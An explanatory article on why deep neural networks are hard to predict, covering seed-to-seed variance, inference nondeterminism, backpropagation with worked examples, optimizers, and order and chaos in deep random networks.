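# Why deep networks become hard to predict: backpropagation, depth and unexpected outputs

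## What a deep network is and what there is to predict about it

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. A computer compares the network's outputs on example data with the outputs its makers want, shifts the weights slightly so as to narrow the gap, and repeats this many thousands of times. Networks of this kind now label photographs, translate between languages, write software and answer questions in chatbots. A network is deep when it applies many simple functions in a row, each to the result of the one before:

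f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

Each of the functions f_1 to f_L is a layer. The network's depth is L, the number of layers. Each layer consists of units, each holding one number, and the network's width is the number of units per layer.

A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result (the constants are parameters too), and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function, stacking layers would add nothing to what the network can compute, because multiplying by one table of weights and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. Two ReLU units are enough to compute |x|, the size of x without its sign, which no straight line can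 match. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds the two.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given data. For an image classifier it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training starts from random weights, the initialisation, and then repeats one small update:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇Loss(θ_old)

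Here θ is the list of all the weights, and ∇Loss is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. Each update usually uses only a small random batch of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A training run is the whole sequence from initialisation to last update. Its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines a training configuration as everything a run needs except the seed, so for a given configuration the outcome depends only on the seed.

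These training runs are long. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained and released language models that each went through 143,000 updates. In the largest models, every update adjusted about 410 million weights. These models are small by current standards.

A transformer language model is a deep network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, where each position can use information from the positions before it, and then outputs a probability for each token that might come next. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specific set of examples. They often then apply reinforcement learning, in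 which they score the model's own outputs and make high-scoring ones more likely.

### Four targets of prediction

Suppose someone knows everything about a planned training run, down to the seed. There are four different things they might want to foretell:

1. the final loss, a single number averaged over many examples;
2. the final weights;
3. the function learned, meaning the outputs the network would give across all possible inputs;
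4. the output on one new input.

The final weights determine the function, which determines every output, and the outputs determine the loss. But knowing the function, outputs and loss would not determine the weights. In the small network for |x|, swapping the two units changes the weights but leaves the function exactly the same, as does doubling the weight going into one unit and halving the weight coming out of it. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about the weights and still be right about everything the network does.

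A prediction can also be right about the loss or accuracy and wrong about many individual answers. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different random choices each time. Every network reached about 76% accuracy, yet any two of them gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images on average. Much of this disagreement was on images that one network got wrong, where a second network gave a different label 45% of the time, but the second also disagreed on nearly 6% of the images that the first got right. Two networks with this accuracy could in principle disagree on anywhere from none of the images to 48% of them, the sum of their error rates.

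Jordan's experiment shows why accuracy can be steady between training runs while results on individual images are not. Jordan ran training 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.15 percentage points. Yet only 36.2% of the networks labelled test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% labelled image 796 correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have labelled both correctly, and 21.83% did. Errors were close to independent across the test set, so they largely averaged out over its ten thousand images. Assuming full independence, Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against a measured 0.149. The errors were close to independent only in fully trained networks. After short training, errors on different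 images tended to occur together, and accuracy varied more between runs than it would if they were independent.

So for image 776 a forecaster can give good odds and still not know the answer. How often networks disagree overall is sometimes predictable too. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them errs. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports the same pattern for networks that share their training data and differ only in the seed. It also proves that the pattern must hold on average if the networks, pooled, are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. The rule can fail when this condition isn't met. In measurements by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, it fits CIFAR-10 well (6.0% error, 5.7% disagreement) but not ImageNet (24% error, 15.2% disagreement).

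In language models, average accuracy is also more consistent between training runs than individual answers are. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

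Of the four targets, the final loss is the one researchers can currently predict best. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that, within one family of networks, the loss follows a power law in computing power, amount of data and network size. Researchers can fit this curve to completed runs and extrapolate, but no theory yet supplies its exponents in advance across realistic cases. As for the final weights, Simon and colleagues write that a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless".

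How reproducible the learned function is remains unsettled. Simon and colleagues describe experiments with diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images when given the same noise. The weights of such models do not even correspond to one another, so here the function is far more reproducible than the weights. For language models, reproducibility seems to depend on size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds differed at successive points in training. The models first converged, then diverged sharply, and then only the larger ones slowly converged again. The largest model in *PolyPythias* is modest in size,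 so the middling agreement found there may overstate how much the seed matters in a large model.

Users see a network's output on individual new inputs, and a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different continuations of just twenty tokens.

### Why the same question gets different answers

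A trained network is a fixed function, so randomness in the network itself does not put the fourth target out of reach. In exact arithmetic, the same weights and input give the same probabilities every time. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently, partly because its answers are sampled from those probabilities and partly because computers round numbers.

The program that turns probabilities into text usually draws the next token at random in proportion to them, a deliberate choice that makes the text more varied. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. Even then, answers to the same prompt can still vary on ordinary servers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked a large open model 1,000 times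 at temperature zero to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which its software adds terms depends on how many requests there are. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of a probability. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, the two texts can differ from there on. *How Much Determinism Can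 Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) also describes the reason as "not stochastic, but numerical". Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. Across several models and processors, rounding had a marked effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1.

When He replaced the software with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a smaller test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Hydari and Iqbal state that the output is fully determined once the weights, the input, the sampling procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment are fixed. A system that also reads live web pages or databases varies for further reasons that no seed controls. Engineers can remove the variation caused by the order of addition if they accept slower runs. This makes an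 answer repeatable but doesn't let anyone know it before running the model.

### Complexity, not opacity

The architecture, data, loss and update rule used to train a deep network are all explicit, and whoever runs the training can record every weight and gradient at every step. People often call deep learning a black box, but Simon and colleagues reject that description of training: "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." In most sciences, including astronomy and biology, researchers have to infer the laws that govern a system from observations, but the rules of training are known in advance because people wrote them.

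A training run can be exactly repeatable. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the initialisation and the order of the data on an ordinary processor, separate runs had identical weights after 10,000 updates. But repeating a run isn't a useful way to predict its result, because a useful prediction must take less computation than the training itself. Nobody has a general method that does this for the final weights of a realistic network.

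According to Simon and colleagues, deep networks are hard to predict because the dynamics of learning are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. The first two properties appear even in a network with two layers, one weight per layer and no nonlinear activation function, f(x) = w_2 · w_1 · x. A small change in w_1 affects the output in proportion to w_2, which the same update also changes, so one cannot work out each weight's effect separately and add the two. A large language model has billions of weights that interact in this way across many layers. The training data add a further difficulty, because one can inspect every example and still have no compact description of what the whole collection contains.

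Simon and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic and argue for a physics of training. They compare it to the theory of gases, which predicts pressure very well without following individual molecules. The comparison is fair for the final loss, but it leaves out a lot, because the quantities that obey simple laws in deep learning are mostly averages over many weights and examples, and an unexpected output is not an average. They accept this limit when they divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology, and place the behaviour of a finished model under psychology, the level farthest from their own.

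Depth is one of several possible sources of this complexity. A shallow network can also have a vast number of interacting weights, too large a learning rate can destabilize training at any depth, and the training data may not determine what a network should do with an unfamiliar input. For each mechanism, we should therefore ask which of the four predictions (final loss, final weights, function learned, output on one new input) depth makes harder, and how.

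## How backpropagation updates nested parameters

Each training step needs a new gradient, which backpropagation computes. A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so its effect is a product of several intermediate effects. The algorithm computes these backwards from the output, using each layer's result to compute the result for the layer before it.

A chain of three layers is enough to show how this works. Each layer has one unit and one weight, and there are no added constants or nonlinear functions:

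y = w_3 · w_2 · w_1 · x

Suppose the input is x = 1 and the weights are w_1 = 0.5, w_2 = 2 and w_3 = 1.5. The correct output is 3, and the loss for an output y is ½(y − 3)².

The forward pass runs the network on the input and stores what each layer produces. Layer 1 produces 0.5, layer 2 produces 1 and layer 3 produces the output, 1.5. The loss is 1.125.

The backward pass begins at the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − 3 = −1.5, so a small increase in the output would lower the loss at a rate of 1.5 per unit. The chain rule of calculus gives the remaining derivatives. When one quantity affects another through an intermediate quantity, the two rates multiply. Since y is w_3 times the stored value 1, the loss changes with w_3 at a rate of −1.5 × 1 = −1.5. The output also changes w_3 = 1.5 times as fast as the value that layer 2 produces, so the loss changes with that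 value at a rate of −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25. Multiplying this rate by layer 2's stored input, 0.5, gives the gradient for w_2. Multiplying it by w_2 instead gives the rate at which the loss changes with layer 1's output, −2.25 × 2 = −4.5.

| Layer | Stored input | Rate of change of the loss with the layer's output | Gradient for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.125 |
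| 1 | 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

### The general rule

In a full network each layer has many units, and lists and tables of numbers take the place of the single numbers above. Layer l computes

z_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l, and then h_l = φ(z_l)

Here h_(l−1) is the list of values from the previous layer, W_l is the table of weights, b_l is the list of added constants and φ is the nonlinear function. The forward pass stores every z_l and h_l.

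Define the error of layer l, written δ_l, as the list of rates at which the loss changes with each entry of z_l. At the output, δ_L follows directly from the loss. For a squared loss and no final nonlinear function, it is the output minus the target. For a classifier with the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, it is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct label. The error of every earlier layer then follows from the error of the layer after it:

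δ_l = φ′(z_l) ⊙ (W_(l+1)ᵀ δ_(l+1))

The raised T means the table's rows and columns are swapped, so the errors travel back along the same connections that carried the signal forward. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so a unit that is off for an example passes back no error for it. Each step of the recursion multiplies the errors by another table of weights, so they can shrink or grow greatly on their way to the early layers.

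Once δ_l is known, the gradients for the layer's own weights take one more multiplication:

∂Loss/∂W_l = δ_l h_(l−1)ᵀ

The gradient for a weight that connects unit i to unit j in the next layer is the error of unit j times the stored value of unit i. The gradient for a unit's added constant is that unit's error. For a batch of examples, the computer averages the gradients.

### Why one backward pass is enough

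Finding a gradient by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network would take 410 million extra runs per update for a model with 410 million weights. Applying the chain rule directly is also impractical, because the effect of an input on an output is a sum over every path between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In a network with four intermediate layers of 256 units each, about 4.3 billion paths connect one input to one output.

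Backpropagation avoids this because the paths share their later parts. The error of a unit contains the combined effect of every path from that unit to the loss, so the layer before can use it without tracing those paths again. Each layer needs two multiplications, one to send the errors back and one to form the weight gradients, and each takes about as much work as the layer's single multiplication in the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the general result that computing the gradient of a single number takes at most a small, fixed multiple of the work needed to compute the number itself. For calculations built only from additions and multiplications, that multiple is three if only the multiplications are counted.

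The result holds only because the loss is a single number. Computing the Jacobian, the full table of rates at which every output changes with every weight, takes more computation in proportion to the number of outputs, and Griewank shows that no method can avoid this in general. So it takes much more computation to find out how a small change in the weights would affect each of a model's answers than to find out how it would affect the average loss.

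Backpropagation also requires memory. The backward pass uses the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the computer has to store them all until the backward pass begins. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest when needed, which takes more time. This technique is called checkpointing.

### Who developed it

Several people found the algorithm independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described it in a 1970 master's thesis unrelated to neural networks. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its result, which requires knowing the rate at which the result changes with every intermediate value. The backward recursion computes these rates. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little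 attention until the late 1980s. Gerardi Ostrowski had used the same idea for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa's thesis.

Paul Werbos applied the method to models that learn from data in his 1974 Harvard dissertation, and to neural networks with several layers in 1982. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it popular. The paper's main contribution was to show what the method could do. In one experiment, they trained a five-layer network on facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt. It learned from 100 of the 104 facts and answered the remaining four correctly. One unit learned to distinguish the English family from the Italian one and another to encode a person's generation, though the input gave only a separate code for each person. Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann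 Le Cun with finding variants of the procedure independently. Backpropagation is now considered a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general technique for computing the derivatives of computer programs, and the survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) treats the two as essentially equivalent.

### From gradient to update

Backpropagation ends when the gradient is complete. How far each weight then moves depends on a separate rule, the optimizer. The simplest is gradient descent, which subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights in the three-layer chain change as follows:

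- w_1 goes from 0.5 to 0.95;
- w_2 goes from 2 to 2.1125;
- w_3 goes from 1.5 to 1.65.

The new output is 0.95 × 2.1125 × 1.65, or about 3.31, and the loss falls from 1.125 to about 0.05.

In stochastic gradient descent, the gradient from each batch only estimates the gradient over all the data. In 1985, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams noted in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that changing the weights after every example departs from true gradient descent, but negligibly if the learning rate is small enough. In their 1986 experiments, they used the whole data set for each update and added momentum, so each change also included a fraction of the previous one.

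Adam, an optimizer from 2014, gives each weight its own step size. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β_1 · m + (1 − β_1) · g

v ← β_2 · v + (1 − β_2) · g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual values of β_1 and β_2 are 0.9 and 0.999. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each weight thus moves by the learning rate times its average gradient divided by its typical gradient size. On the first update, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the three-layer chain, Adam would raise all three weights by 0.1, to 0.6, 2.1 and 1.6, for an output of 2.02, compared with 3.31 for plain gradient descent from the same gradient.

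A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, which is known as weight decay. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, calls AdamW the standard choice for large language models. Muon, now a serious competitor, treats a layer's weights as one table and evens out the size of the update in different directions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pre-training, with AdamW still handling some parts of such networks. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes TEON, a further development of Muon that accounts for correlations between layers.

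Predicting the next update under plain gradient descent requires the current weights and the batch. Adam also requires the running averages, so two networks with identical weights can update differently on the same batch if their histories differ.

### Why the output overshoots

The gradient also predicts the effect of the update. At the starting weights, the output changes at a rate of 3 per unit change in w_1, 0.75 for w_2 and 1 for w_3. Plain gradient descent changed the weights by 0.45, 0.1125 and 0.15. Multiplying each change by its rate and adding the results gives a predicted increase of 1.58, to an output of 3.08. The actual output after the update is 3.31.

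The difference arises because each rate is correct only while the other two weights stay fixed, and the update moves all three. The rate for w_1 is 3 because w_2 × w_3 = 3. After the update that product is about 3.49, so the increase in w_1 has a larger effect than its rate implied. Writing Δ_1, Δ_2 and Δ_3 for the three changes and multiplying out (w_1 + Δ_1)(w_2 + Δ_2)(w_3 + Δ_3) gives the old output, three terms with a single change in each, which make up the prediction, and four interaction terms:

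| Weights that change together | Interaction term | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 and w_2 | Δ_1 · Δ_2 · w_3 | 0.076 |
| w_1 and w_3 | Δ_1 · w_2 · Δ_3 | 0.135 |
| w_2 and w_3 | w_1 · Δ_2 · Δ_3 | 0.008 |
| all three | Δ_1 · Δ_2 · Δ_3 | 0.008 |

They add up to 0.227, which is the whole gap. Depth causes all of it in this example, because the output of a single layer, y = w · x, changes exactly as its gradient predicts.

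The loss is curved even for one layer. Extending its initial slope in a straight line predicts a loss of −1.25 after the update, which is impossible for a squared error. Interactions between layers therefore explain only part of the difference between the predicted and actual loss.

A chain of L layers has 2^L − L − 1 interaction terms. Each weight in the product can appear at its old value or as a change, which makes 2^L combinations. One of these is the old output, and L contain a single change. The rest are interaction terms, 4 for three layers and 1,013 for ten.

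Most of these terms are tiny when the steps are small. A term with two changes shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and a term with three changes shrinks with the cube. If the learning rate in the example is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the predicted increase in the output falls by a factor of ten, but the gap falls by a factor of about 100, to 0.0022. The gap is then 1.4% of the predicted increase instead of 14%.

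How small a step must be depends on the depth. If every weight in a chain grows by the same percentage, the output changes like this:

| Layers | Growth of each weight | Predicted growth of the output | Actual growth of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.03% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 159% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 170% |

The accuracy of the prediction depends roughly on the number of layers times the relative change in each. A change of 1% per weight is small enough for an accurate prediction in a chain of three layers but far too large in a chain of a hundred.

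*Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, uses the same kind of chain to explain why learning rates are hard to choose. An interaction term contains the product of all the weights that did not change, which can be negligible or, if those weights are larger than 1, exponentially large. Some optimizers account for interactions between pairs of weights. Newton's method, the best known, needs a table with one entry for every pair, or about 1.7 × 10^17 entries for 410 million weights. It still omits interactions among three or more weights, which the textbook describes as hopeless to include in an optimizer.

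A remedy that takes less computation is to change the network by adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an update to the early layers makes these values larger or more spread out, the rescaling removes that change before it can combine with the updates to later layers.

### How small steps add up

A small enough learning rate makes each separate prediction accurate, but it doesn't remove the interactions. Every update to w_1 slightly changes the gradients for w_2 and w_3, and the next update uses those new gradients.

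Suppose the three-layer chain trains with extremely small steps until its output is 3. The weights end at about 0.857, 2.118 and 1.654, and the rate for w_1 rises from 3 to 3.50. Estimating the end point from the first gradient alone, with the initial rates held fixed, gives weights of 0.926, 2.107 and 1.642. The predicted output at those weights is 3, but the actual output is 3.20. Smaller steps do not remove this error, because it comes from the total distance that the weights travel.

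This is why it is hard to skip ahead in a training run. Getting the gradient at step 1,000 generally requires computing the 999 updates before it. The accumulated change in the gradients is a greater obstacle to forecasting the final weights than the error in any one step.

### Interactions between layers in real networks

A chain with one unit per layer is a very special network, so it is worth asking how much of this carries over. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, proved a similar result for networks with full tables of weights. If r_k is the size of the change in layer k relative to the size of its weights, the relative change in the output is at most

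(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2) … (1 + r_L) − 1

times a factor that depends on the nonlinear function and on how unevenly the tables of weights stretch different inputs. This is an upper limit, and in a wide network many of the changes may partly cancel. In the three-layer chain they all push the same way, and the actual change equals the limit exactly, with a factor of one.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. They trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. At ten points in training, they moved all the weights various distances along the negative gradient and recorded the loss and the change in the first layer's gradient. Both grew almost exponentially with distance in the 16-layer network, but much more mildly in the 2-layer one. From a simplified model of such networks, they derived a condition that guarantees a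 step will lower the loss. For a step exactly along the negative gradient, the relative change in each of the L layers must stay below 2^(1/L) − 1, which is 41% for 2 layers and 4.4% for 16.

Pairs of weights within a layer also interact, though, and this has little to do with depth. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) divides curvature's contribution to a step's effect on the loss into a part within layers and a part between layers. Muon lowers the loss more than Adam mainly because curvature adds less to the loss when Muon takes a step. In the middle and late stages of pre-training, most of that advantage comes from within layers. Comparing two optimizers doesn't measure the absolute size of the interactions between layers, but it does show that much of the change in loss that the gradient doesn't predict can come from within layers.

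Lee measured directly how a change in one layer affects what the others learn. The experiment used 1,024 small five-layer networks, which learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Lee trained half with AdamW and half with a method that adds random noise to every step. At many points in training, Lee copied a network, changed the weights of one layer in the copy by roughly a tenth of their size, and trained the copy and the original under identical conditions. Any later difference in the other layers was due to that change.

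Such a push can change another layer's gradient in two ways. It changes the network's output, and therefore the error that backpropagation sends to every layer. It also changes the weights and stored values that multiply this error on its way back. The second effect was at most 2% as large as the first in the networks trained with AdamW, and between 5% and 16% as large in the noisy networks. It should be small in networks that already fit their training data, because the changed weights and values multiply an error that is close to zero. So at this stage the layers influence one another mostly through the output they share.

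Any layer can affect any other by this route, but the influence became orderly as training went on. Early in training, adjacent layers responded to each other most, layers two apart less and layers three apart least in only 30.3% of the AdamW networks. Late in training, this order held in 99.6%. Among the noisy networks with usable measurements, the share rose from 26.1% to 92.1%. Lee attributes the order to neighbouring layers lining up, so that each layer responds most to the strongest pattern the previous one produces. This is encouraging for predicting training, since a system is far easier to describe when its parts interact mainly with their neighbours. But the evidence comes from five-layer networks on a single arithmetic task, and nobody has yet shown the same in a language model.

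Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much the layers of language models depend on one another when they compute an answer. They switched off every combination of layers within small groups of adjacent layers, and isolated the part of the result that appears only when the whole group is active. For two layers, this part is the result with both active, minus the results with each one alone, plus the original input. They expressed its size relative to the change made by the last layer of the group. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, this relative size rose during training from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six layers, and from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs. It rose in all seven models they studied, for every group size from two to six.

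These figures suggest that training produces most of the interactions among many layers, which are almost absent at the start. An account of a language model that treats each layer's contribution separately should therefore work better before training than after. The figures do not measure how wrong a gradient is, because switching off a layer is a much larger change than a training step.

### What the gradient leaves open

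The gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current weights, but not how the loss changes further away. Early critics of the method worried most about local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that gradient descent is not guaranteed to avoid local minima, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in a poor one. They saw this only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections provided paths around the minima.

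A harder problem for prediction is that many different sets of weights usually give a low loss. In the three-layer chain, any three weights whose product is 3 give a loss of zero, and the starting weights determine which set training reaches. With very small steps, weights that start at 0.5, 2 and 1.5 end at 0.857, 2.118 and 1.654. Weights that start at 1, 1 and 1.5, which give the same initial output, end at about 1.32, 1.32 and 1.73. Both final sets compute the same function, 3x, so in this case only the weights are hard to predict.

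With nonlinear functions, the solutions can give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. The functions 3x and 3 · ReLU(x) both give 3 when x is 1, so both have zero loss on the single training example. When x is −1, 3x gives −3 and 3 · ReLU(x) gives 0. The gradient depends only on the training data, where both functions have zero loss, so it is zero for both and further training on that example would change neither.

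Lee's experiment contains an example of this. All 512 networks trained with AdamW had the same architecture and trained on the same 40% of the possible sums, and every update used all of that data. The networks differed only in their random initial weights. All of them learned to answer every training question correctly, but in 14 of them, accuracy on the remaining 60% of the sums never rose above 3%.

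## What repeated layers do to signals and gradients

The forward pass, like the backward pass, multiplies by another table of weights at every layer, so a factor that looks harmless in one layer can become enormous or negligible after a hundred. Two ReLU units are enough to show this in the forward direction. Together they compute the tent function:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1/2, only the first unit is active, so T rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2. Above 1/2, the second unit is also active and reduces the slope by 4 to -2, so T falls back to 0 at x = 1.

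A deep network can apply the tent to its own output. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes on to 1, it falls back to 0. A second tent therefore draws its full shape twice, which makes four straight pieces instead of two. Each further tent doubles the number of pieces, so a stack of L tents has 2^L pieces between 0 and 1, each with a slope of 2^L or −2^L. With 20 tents there are 1,048,576 pieces, and moving the input from 0 to 0.00000095, about one millionth, moves the output from 0 to 1.

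The table follows two inputs that start 0.001 apart:

| Tents applied | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.402 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.272 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The gap between the two outputs doubles with each tent map until it is about as wide as the whole range. After that, knowing one output doesn't help predict the other.

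Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used stacked tents to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. The task is to label 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Telgarsky puts an extra ReLU around each tent, so k tents take 2k layers of two units, and they label every point correctly. For k = 43, that is 172 units, while a two-layer network with 524,288 units in each layer still gets at least a sixth of the points wrong. The proof works by counting the linear pieces in each function. Adding two functions with ten pieces each gives at most 20 pieces, but feeding one into the other can give 100, so the number of pieces can grow much faster with depth than with width. The number of distinct weights matters little here, since every tent can use the same few. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*,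 a 2026 survey, describes a later version of the theorem that covers shallow networks of any fixed depth, not just two layers.

The doubling also depends on the height of the tent. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that a tent scaled to less than half its height gains no pieces when stacked. Its output never reaches 1/2, so the next copy uses only its rising side, and the stack shrinks the original shape. At 0.4 of the full height, the rising slope is 0.8, and after 20 copies it is 0.8^20, or about 0.01. The paper also shows that the advantage of depth disappears if a network's complexity is measured by a norm that accumulates any enlargement at each layer, instead of by its number of units. Depth only repeats what a single layer does to differences, whether it makes them grow or shrink.

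### Order and chaos in random networks

Training starts from random weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked out what a deep stack of random layers does to its inputs. They used mean field theory, a method from physics that here treats each layer as so wide that random differences between individual weights average out. They drew both the weights and the added constants at random, giving each weight mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width of the previous layer.

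The overall size of the signal soon stops depending on the input, often within four layers. What still distinguishes two inputs is the correlation between the values they produce in a layer, which is 1 when those values are the same. Whether two nearly identical inputs grow more or less alike depends on one quantity:

χ = σ_w² × (the average of φ′(z)²)

Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and the average is over the values z that a unit typically receives. χ (chi) is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs. For comparison, a tent has a slope of 2 or −2, so it multiplies small squared distances by 4.

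If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Nearby inputs move closer together at each layer, and a deep enough network gives the same output for every input. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart. Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the circle became tangled when the weights were large. In the chaotic phase, the curvature of the function grows exponentially with depth but not with width. The researchers call the chaos transient because a network has a finite number of layers.

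Both phases destroy information. In the ordered phase all inputs end up alike, and in the chaotic phase they all end up equally unlike, whether or not they were similar to begin with. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how fast this happens. The correlation approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers ξ, so that what is left of the original information after l layers is proportional to e^(−l/ξ). In the ordered phase,

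ξ = 1 / |ln χ|

This gives 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1, the boundary between the phases, ξ is infinite and information can travel through any number of layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues then tested whether ξ limits training. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with a range of initial weight variances. Networks learned when their depth was at most about 6ξ, which is 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and 597 for χ = 0.99. They could not explain the factor of six. The limit didn't visibly depend on the data set, the length of training or the optimizer. So for networks of this kind, we can calculate before the first update whether training will make progress, but not what the network will learn. The theory covers only fully connected networks, where every unit receives the whole previous layer. It excludes activation functions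 that can grow without bound, such as the ReLU, because the size of the signal may then never settle.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The backward pass runs through the same layers. If J_k is the Jacobian of layer k, the table of rates at which its values z_k change with z_(k−1), then the recursion for the errors becomes a single product:

δ_l = J_(l+1)ᵀ J_(l+2)ᵀ … J_Lᵀ δ_L

If every factor multiplies the error by 0.9, a hundred layers shrink it to 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, of its original size, while factors of 1.1 enlarge it by 1.1^100, or about 13,800 times. Researchers call these cases vanishing and exploding gradients. Plain gradient descent with one learning rate would barely change the early layers' weights when gradients vanish, and would change them far too much when gradients explode.

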